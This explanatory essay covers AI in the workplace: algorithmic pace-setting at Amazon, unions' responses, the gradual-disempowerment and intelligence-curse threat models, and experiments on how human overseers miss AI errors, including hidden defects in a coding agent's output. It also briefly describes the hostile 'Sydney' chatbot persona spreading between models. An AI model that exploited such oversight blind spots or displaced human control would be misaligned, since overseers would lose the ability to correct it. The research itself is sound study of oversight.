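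According to the OECD, 60% of managers who use the tools think they make better decisions with them, partly because they have more information and more autonomy. Braverman would expect this. But 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. Managers who cannot follow the logic have not gained much control themselves, and it may have passed to head office, to the vendor, or to no one.

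### Workers who wear the system

In the closest kind of hybrid workforce, the worker wears part of the system, as in voice-directed picking. A warehouse worker puts on a headset, and a synthetic voice names an aisle and a shelf. She walks there and reads out the digits printed on the shelf so the software can verify her location. The voice then gives her a quantity, and she hears the next location only after she confirms it.

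This leaves her hands and eyes free, an advantage over a paper list. But the list showed her the whole order, so she could plan her own route, save the heavy boxes for last or slow down after a hard stretch. The voice gives her one step at a time, and the software can log how long each takes.

Other equipment divides control in similar ways:

| Equipment | What it does | What the company usually sets | What the worker usually decides |
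|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Registers each item and restarts the clock | The target time between scans | How she moves between scans |
| Display headset | Shows the next item or repair step in front of her eyes | The order of the steps | Whether to report a wrong instruction |
| Body sensor | Counts bends and twists and buzzes at a risky one | What counts as risky and who sees the data | Whether to heed the buzz |
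| Exoskeleton | Takes some load off her back or shoulders with springs or motors | How much work it expects from someone wearing it | How the frame fits and how strongly it supports her |

A worker who wears an exoskeleton can adjust its straps, but her employer sets her lifting target, which often matters more than any setting on the device. Suppose the exoskeleton makes each lift a fifth easier. If the employer leaves the target alone, she goes home less tired, but if it raises the target enough, she goes home as tired as before and the employer gets the benefit. Many employers can also require workers to wear the equipment, so that anyone who refuses risks losing the job.

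### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouses are a well-documented case of software setting the pace of people's work. Staff of the Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 people and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, while Amazon supplied 285 documents. The company's internal documents are harder to dismiss than the interviews, because the interviewees volunteered and their accounts cannot show how common an experience is. Amazon points out in its reply that the interviewees make up less than 0.02% of its American frontline staff.

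Workers who seal small packages described a target of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Another worker had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans, and toilet trips, stretching and machine breakdowns counted against him. Amazon's records describe an employee with 48 minutes of idle time who said he had needed the toilet several times. A manager excused 14 minutes and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

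Amazon compares workers each week with others doing the same job in the same building, and may discipline the slowest 5%, though it says it rarely dismisses anyone this way. In its reply, Amazon calls its expectations reasonable because they reflect what each site's team achieves. Most people can therefore meet them, but if everyone speeds up out of fear, the standard rises too, and somebody is always in the slowest 5%. In 2020 the system flagged those workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee's staff could not establish whether that safeguard still exists.

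An internal Amazon project illustrates the company's control over the pace of work. Around 2021, Project Elderwand studied people who pick items from shelves that robots bring to them. It set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to protect the lower back, while the average worker made 2,398. The team proposed that the workstation screen, which set the pace, stop assigning tasks to anyone working too fast and prompt them to rest. After a small trial, Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says the intervention was ineffective, and a company witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries, and the Senate HELP Committee notes that Amazon could have lowered the target instead.

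Project Soteria began in 2020, when Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining people for slow work and given them more time off because of the pandemic. The project's analysts linked both changes to fewer injuries and asked to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing concern about "negatively impacting rate/productivity". In 2022 the analysts proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each robot arrived, and Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check their work. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries, and suggested that slower ones might be more prone to injury to begin with. But it had no data on workers' targets and could not follow individuals over time, so some of the slow workers may have been slow because they were already hurt.

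Whether the pace of work causes injuries is disputed. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon replies that its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023 while deliveries got faster, and that a Washington state judge, after six weeks of testimony, found that regulators had not shown its pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling is serious evidence in Amazon's favour. The faster deliveries are weaker evidence, because Amazon itself says they come mainly from storing goods closer to customers, so they reveal little about the effect of making pickers work faster.

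In December 2024 Amazon settled a group of federal cases over strains and similar injuries. The US Department of Labor says the agreement requires the company to assess the risk of such injuries across its facilities and put controls in place. Amazon stresses that the government withdrew nine of ten citations and did not order it to adopt new safety controls.

The question of control depends less on who is right about injuries. Amazon's executives weighed 1,940 picks against 2,398, and there is no sign that the pickers had any say in the decision. Their immediate bosses had little. One low-level manager said she had to check on the slowest workers every shift, and that her own superiors judged her by the results. She disliked pushing someone who might be having a bad day. The view therefore needs to be more precise about who gains control. Here, control went to those who set the targets,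 and the managers on the warehouse floor were under pressure from targets too.

### Authority moves and blame stays

Outside warehouses, Lee and colleagues found three arrangements. The doctors they interviewed still made the final decision and used AI as an assistant. The bankers had to explain loan decisions an AI system had made. In the management cases, which included hiring and fast scheduling decisions, everyone was expected to follow the system's output.

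The bankers still had to answer for decisions after the authority to make them had passed to the system, which Lee and colleagues call *accountability-authority asymmetry*. One banker described two friends in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise. This asymmetry resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the worker faces disappointed customers every day instead of investigators after a crash. The study cannot show how often this happens, because it draws on 16 interviews chosen to provide contrasting cases. The doctors' experience does show that bringing in AI need not take the decision away from the worker.

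### AI that gives workers more control

Some AI tools give people abilities they lacked. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during a chat, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. Agents with access resolved about 14% more problems per hour. Novices and low-skilled agents gained about a third, while the most experienced gained little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with six months' experience and no assistant.

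Later studies have mostly found similar results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined trials with nearly 5,000 software developers at three companies and found that a coding assistant raised completed tasks by about 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI adviser with small-business owners in Kenya and found that those who had been doing well improved, while those who had been struggling did worse. Novices may gain most when the task requires little judgment. A support agent gets a draft answer to the customer's question, whereas a business owner has to judge which advice suits her shop.

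Part of the call-centre result fits Braverman's argument. The assistant learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, so the company could take their know-how and pass it to newcomers. This made the newcomers better at their jobs, but it also made the experts somewhat easier to replace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for supplying such data.

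Tools that open up specialist work are a better counterexample. The accountant in Anthropic's research doesn't know Python, but she can get a bookkeeping script written without waiting for the IT department. She both plans the work and carries it out with the agent's help, whereas Taylor separated planning from execution. She has this control because she chooses the task and can reject the result. The recruiting director's team could also reject the AI's recommendation, but they had to defend each refusal. An employer can therefore use a helpful tool to supervise workers by requiring them to justify disagreeing with it.

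Employers can also have good reasons to limit workers' discretion. A supply-chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when people ignore the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else." Warehouse shifts and hospital rotas need coordination, which is a reason to have common rules but doesn't settle who should write them.

### How workers have won control back

Some workers resist informally. A crew member at a multinational chain said staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspection, then went back to doing what they preferred. At Amazon, one worker timed herself on her watch and another kept a notebook so they could answer questions about idle time. These tactics help people get through a shift but don't change the systems' settings.

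Works councils can influence how workplace technology is set up. In Germany, employees elect these councils, and the Works Constitution Act gives them a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. An employer that wants such a system has to reach an agreement with the council or go to a conciliation board. The council can use this right to limit which data managers see and to bar them from using the data to discipline individuals. Since 2021 it has also been able to call in an outside expert when it has to assess AI.

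The OECD figures are consistent with worker representation limiting the use of these tools. Tools that evaluate workers are far less common in the four European countries than in the United States, and Germany has the lowest rate of monitoring tools of the four, at 64%. The OECD lists regulation and negotiation with workers among several possible reasons. In all four countries, managers whose firms had no such tools gave staff resistance as the second most common reason for not having them, after cost. But rates are lower still in Japan, which the OECD connects with a less digitalised business sector, so worker representation may not explain all of the difference.

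Unions have sometimes given up control in exchange for money and job security. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, longshoremen on the US West Coast let employers bring in machinery and drop old work rules. In return, registered workers got protection against layoffs and a fund that paid for early retirement. They shared in the gains but had much less say afterwards over how the docks worked.

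Hollywood screenwriters gained more say over the use of AI in their work in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Under their contract, studios cannot require a writer to use generative AI, must disclose when material they give a writer came from AI, and cannot use AI output to reduce a writer's credit. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals while allowing some new equipment with job protections.

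Warehouse workers have made some headway through legislation. By the end of 2024, four US states had laws requiring warehouse employers to disclose their quotas and the penalties for missing them. Disclosure does not give workers the power to change those quotas. Khan (2026) surveys American bills on human review in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* and considers union contracts a crucial model because they can address the details of a particular workplace.

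In the claims office, such a contract could cap the number of decisions each overseer makes per hour, bar managers from ranking overseers by speed, and give overseers access to the logs and a say in setting the thresholds. A cap of 20 decisions an hour would allow three minutes per claim. The several dozen handlers who used to run the office could have backed these demands by refusing to work, but five overseers have less leverage because the agents can keep paying and refusing claims without them.

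## The view that institutions stop depending on people

Some researchers think people could lose their leverage over institutions in general, much as the claims staff lost theirs over the insurer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments treat people fairly well partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end this dependence one role at a time. They think employers may lose control along with workers, because competition leaves employers little choice about how far to automate. Critics of algorithmic management instead expect employers to gain the control that workers lose.

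### The argument step by step

The thesis of gradual disempowerment rests on five premises:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. Machines become the cheaper or better choice in each of these roles.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that hold back.
4. As institutions need people less, the pressure to serve them weakens.
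5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

If all five hold, people could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The paper treats another kind of influence as more important: institutions need people. This is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Companies therefore sell mostly to people, who can buy things mainly because they work. A government that taxes those people has a reason to pay for schools. It also needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can apply a harsh rule leniently,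 as the old claims handlers did.

If the insurer keeps its handlers on principle, a rival with 40 agents charges less, and customers start to leave. The insurer's managers must then automate or let the company shrink, whatever they think of it. A company can also copy an AI system cheaply, while a handler takes years to train, and employing one means paying payroll taxes and following safety rules. If students think agents will soon settle all the claims, fewer of them will train as handlers, and the insurer will need agents even more. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially over weapons.

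Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today, living on investments or state payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is wealthy.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran short of them. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves, that limit weakens. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now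 adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the spreading, and the paper acknowledges that the harm was small.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the economy, culture or the state to correct one of the others only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for instance, citizens who lived on the payments would depend on the state and no longer have any economic power over it. Companies can also use their money against the public, as tobacco firms did for decades when they influenced both policy and attitudes to smoking.

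### Why obedient machines would not prevent it

This can happen without an AI system that seeks power or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Much AI safety research aims to make each system do what its designers intend, which researchers call alignment. Suppose engineers succeed, and each of the 40 agents does exactly what the insurer wants. The insurer still replaces its handlers, because its rivals have replaced theirs. Thousands of other employers do the same for similarly ordinary reasons. People's influence shrinks even though no machine has disobeyed, and they have no single event to resist.

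In some roles, obedience makes AI systems more dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI systems partly because these would not challenge authority out of personal conviction, as human officials sometimes do. An automated police force could be more dangerous because it tracked its commanders' reasons very well, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. Engineers could in principle build police robots that refuse unlawful orders, but a government that wants obedience has little reason to buy them.

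The paper therefore calls for research on aligning whole institutions as well as single systems. It also suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. It treats limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

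### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by asking why powerful organisations invest in ordinary people. They give two reasons: people produce profits and taxes, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power through elections or revolt. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason and, they fear, weaken the second.

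Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, they expect control to pass, at least for a while, to the people who run AI companies, own land and energy, or govern the states that tax them. This makes their view closer to Braverman's, but on a larger scale.

Some people object that customers will always want humans in certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want a human teacher, but someone has to fund the school, and a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to do so.

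Drago and Laine's main analogy is the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse than others economically or politically. It draws on research about *rentier states*, which live largely on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They suggest that governments will have fallen under the resource curse if they come to depend on taxes from AI companies as oil states depend on oil.

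They admit that oil states vary. Their best comparison comes from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services and cut child mortality from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

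That explanation offers some hope, since it means rulers may look after people whose work they do not need. Drago and Laine doubt it would hold for an autocracy with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and defeat it with drones. They also expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army.

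People who take these arguments seriously disagree widely about the odds. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar outcome but calls it a tail risk, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. The researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch's estimate, like Carvalho's assessment, is a personal judgement.

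### What the oil states show

Political scientists have tested the oil half of the analogy in hundreds of studies. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed them and found robust evidence that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments last longer. A meta-analysis he cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. No country with a high income from oil and gas has successfully become democratic since 1960.

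The reason is less clear. Early scholars of the rentier state thought that a government that does not need to tax its people does not need to answer to them either, an idea others later shortened to "no representation without taxation". But Ross reports no consensus on the mechanism. Oil's effect on authoritarian rule seems to have appeared only after the 1970s, and other minerals do not seem to have it. This is awkward for Drago and Laine, whose argument depends on the mechanism. If money that comes without citizens' labour frees a government from its citizens, we might expect copper to do the same, although few countries earn as much from copper as others do from oil.

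Some sceptics suspect that the causation runs the other way, with badly governed countries pumping more oil. In a later version of the review, Ross (2015) answers that bad government leads to less drilling, because investors stay away. Per square kilometre, rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining as developing or former Soviet countries. This pattern would tend to make any resource curse look weaker in the data than it is.

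Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that most published studies support a resource curse, but argue that it is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small states on the peninsula's eastern shore distort the statistics through survivorship bias, and they find no evidence of a curse once they correct for it. They add that oil may even have helped some new democracies last in recent decades. They point to Mexico and Indonesia, which became democratic despite producing a great deal of oil. Ross counts Mexico's oil income as modest, so the dispute is partly about how much oil a country needs to count as an oil state.

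Even if Ross is right, the oil analogy supports the intelligence curse less well for democracies than for dictatorships. The most robust finding in Ross's review is that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic, not that it brings down democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study in which countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the political damage. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed as well as Norway.

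AI revenue would also reach the government less directly. A rentier state, in the strict definition, receives payments directly from foreign buyers, whereas AI profits would go first to private companies, many of whose customers may be domestic. The government would therefore still have to tax someone. It might then answer to a few large companies instead of to nobody, which is perhaps no better for citizens.

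The biggest gap in the comparison with oil is that oil never replaced teachers, soldiers or officials. Drago and Laine have good reason to think that replacing them would make AI's effects worse than oil's, but evidence from oil states cannot show how rulers would behave if they no longer needed these people, because rulers there still do.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh leave out most of what sociologists know about how societies react to new technology. In both scenarios, each harm contributes to the next. Jedlička points out that harm also provokes reactions that slow it down, and he thinks the scenarios reduce the public to onlookers.

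People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. Fear of advanced AI could likewise change what governments and companies do before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*, meaning that the expected arrival of a technology causes a break in social life strong enough to redirect the technology. Warnings about disempowerment could then help to prevent it.

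As historical examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. His present-day examples include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Psychology could also affect which side people take, since some resist when they feel they are losing a freedom, while others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them.

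Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. He expects countries to diverge because the European Union has stricter AI law and a tradition of protecting workers, China has binding rules and tight political control, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures.

These are good reasons to doubt that the change would be smooth. They are weaker objections to the thesis itself, because Kulveit and colleagues expect some countries to hold back and argue that those countries will lose power to the ones that do not. They also briefly discuss revolt, and think AI surveillance could let a state predict unrest and stop it.

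The history offers little support to either side. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the troops obeyed, so human soldiers are not always the safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The screenwriters won concessions, but the studios still needed their scripts. If resistance works best while an institution still needs the people who resist, its timing matters a great deal. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power.

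### Votes, property and AI advocates

Another objection is that people's rights do not depend on their work. Pensioners and people too ill to work can vote, own homes and collect dividends. If AI makes companies more profitable, people who own shares or have pension funds could live well without being needed.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that people who can work have protected those who cannot. Most workers expect to grow old, and many have elderly parents. When the Nazi regime murdered disabled people, protests by relatives and clergy helped push it to halt its central gassing programme in 1941, though it went on killing by other means. If almost nobody's work were needed, this kind of protection might weaken.

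But the premise that institutions serve the people they need also has historical counterexamples. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, whom the law treated as property. Under the old English and American rules of coverture, a married woman could work all her life without controlling her wages. Being needed helps mainly those who are free to refuse, and that freedom depends partly on law. The premise is therefore plausible only in a weaker form, that institutions serve people partly because they need them.

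Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but worry that politicians will increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, so that elections decide less than they used to. On property, they cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. However, many aristocrats stayed rich, so the example supports the idea of relative disempowerment better than that of absolute disempowerment.

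People could also use AI to defend themselves. If the claims agents wrongly refused 300 storm claims over a weekend, the customers' own agents could find one another and file a joint complaint by Monday. Kulveit and colleagues similarly recommend AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and keep up with automated institutions.

Drago and Laine like the idea of AI that helps people coordinate, but expect AI to replace workers before it transforms institutions. They compare their own hope to the ancient shift from bronze to iron, an example they borrow from research on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors held the best weapons. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary soldiers, and power became less concentrated. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that similarly keeps ordinary people economically relevant, because they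 do not think better institutions alone would be stable.

An AI advocate could give a customer better arguments, but the insurer would still need a reason to listen. Its current reasons include courts, regulators and the risk of losing her business. As long as these still work, the advocate makes each of them more useful to her, which makes it less likely that institutions will stop depending on people. But she may also depend on the company that runs her advocate, and the insurer can probably afford a better advocate.

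### Which parts have happened

Some of the premises describe things people can already see, but each also includes a prediction.

| Premise | What people can observe now | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Many oil-rich autocracies have lasted unusually long, though scholars dispute why | Losing this need would outweigh votes, law and custom |
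| Machines become the cheaper choice | Agents do some office work, and AI companies have begun to hand over parts of their research | Machines will replace people in nearly every role, including soldiers and officials |
| Competition punishes those who hold back | Companies and states compete to develop and adopt AI | Those that keep people in charge will lose out |
| The pressure to serve people weakens | Most governments still rely heavily on taxing people | Governments will neglect citizens whose work they no longer need |
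| Losses reinforce one another | Companies use money to influence policy and opinion | The losses will become impossible to reverse |

The strongest evidence against the thesis is that labour's share of American GDP stayed stable during a century in which machines took over one task after another. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines did narrow jobs and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with them in almost all thinking work. The past cannot settle whether labour will lose its value this time. Simulations such as the one in Sahoo (2026), *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, cannot settle it either, because that simulation's dates for the loss of human capacity depend on mechanisms it assumes.

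Better measurement would help. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the complexity of new laws and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. In the claims office, agents decide nearly every claim, but managers still decide whether to keep the agents, so people still run the insurer by the last of these measures.

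## Can a person catch a machine's mistakes?

Organisations that put people in charge of AI agents usually expect those people to catch the agents' mistakes. Approval rates cannot show whether they do, so researchers plant errors in a machine's output and count how many of the errors people find.

### How people miss errors

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission), according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

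Complacency means monitoring a machine less because it has usually been right. An overseer who has just seen 500 sound decisions may not open the photographs for the next one. Anchoring means being drawn towards the first answer one sees. If the screen shows a repair estimate of £2,000, the overseer's own estimate will tend to end up near that figure, and a colleague's note could have the same effect.

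Any of these can end with an overseer approving the same wrong refusal. To tell them apart, researchers change one feature of the task at a time:

| What researchers change | What they look for | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Some people get wrong advice and others get none | Lower accuracy with the advice than without it | Automation bias |
| The machine has been more or less reliable so far | Less time and fewer opened files when it has been reliable | Complacency |
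| People see the machine's answer before or after they judge for themselves | Judgements closer to the answer when it comes first | Anchoring |
| The same advice seems to come from a machine or a human expert | More agreement with the machine | Deference to machines in particular, not to advice in general |

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students an automated aid for a simulated flight task and had others watch the instruments without one. The aid sometimes failed to report an event that the instruments showed. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97%.

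### When people and AI do better together

Later experiments paired people with AI on tasks such as reading scans and spotting fake reviews. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving the whole task to the better one would therefore have been more accurate on average.

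The results depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Together they did better than either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study in the collection found both patterns with the same type of interface. In identifying birds in photographs, people were 81% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

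The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, as claims overseers do (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but there were few such experiments and the gain could be due to chance.

These experiments used systems that are now old, so their average results are weak evidence about today's agents. The finding that results depend on whether the person or the machine is better at the task is more likely to hold. If it does, adding a human decision-maker will lower accuracy on more tasks as machines improve.

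### Better machines and less attention

A better machine may also give people less reason to pay attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their tool was.

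Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% tool spent roughly nine or ten seconds more, while those with the 85% tool spent about as long as people with no tool. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort. The more accurate the machine, the less likely a check is to change the decision, so people check less. In the model, a more accurate machine can lead to worse decisions overall, though Dell'Acqua assumes that anyone who checks is always right.

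The experiment gives only weak support to that last prediction. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's estimates that recruiters made the right decision 75.4% of the time with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the stronger one. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The weaker tool had a clearer advantage only on a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, and even that result was borderline. Collins adds that the instructions described the two tools with different words as well as different numbers, so it is unclear which the recruiters reacted to.

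Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have done much better if they had accepted everything it recommended. Even recruiters who were told their tool was more than 99% accurate overruled about 15% of its recommendations, nearly always wrongly. These recruiters may have paid too little attention to the applications, but they also trusted their own judgement too much.

### Radiologists shown wrong readings

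Experienced professionals also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating each time. Its first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

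| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is striking, but the comparison is with cases where the advice was right, so part of the drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. The experiment was also a simulation, so the radiologists' decisions affected no patients. However, other studies suggest that wrong advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below its baseline.

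### Checking language models and agents

Language models give longer and more fluent answers than the systems in most of these experiments. In one experiment, doctors' main difficulty seemed to be using a model's good answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model for a set of written cases. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

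*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested how a language model's errors affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The physicians were trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those who received some wrong recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower than the control group, which received error-free advice and scored 84.9%.

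*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. The extra work made people less likely to reject wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic traits did.

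In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of supervising an agent. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed some automatic checks in two, and code that passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

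Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only six people and the other seven. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect, partly because fixing it took time. Some participants looked for problems and still missed the defect, either because their tests could not reveal it or because they misread evidence of it.

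People also seem to be poor judges of how well they are checking. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. An overseer in the claims office who feels sure of her approvals may therefore be no better at catching errors than a colleague who has doubts.

### People who resisted wrong advice

Some people notice when a machine is wrong, even under pressure to follow it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports the county should investigate, with the help of a risk score that software calculates from public records. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that screeners had been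 less likely to follow the wrong ones, even when overruling a score required a supervisor's approval.

This study has an advantage over the laboratory experiments because the screeners were doing their real jobs and nobody had planted the errors. Besides seeing the score, the screeners had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history. But the finding concerns one county, and it does not mean that screeners caught every wrong score.

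In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, in which other evidence pointed against the advice. None of the experiments found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. This is consistent with the radiologists' results, since people can follow wrong advice from a machine without trusting it more than they would trust a person.

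In the experiment with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the largest experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think they were more alert to discrimination because the experiment took place soon after a scandal over how the Dutch authorities had pursued childcare-benefit fraud.

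If overseers follow advice selectively, their average override rate will not reveal it. An overseer in the claims office might question fraud warnings about customers from her own neighbourhood but accept them about customers from a poorer one. Her overall record would look careful, but customers from the poorer area would get less protection from the agents' mistakes.

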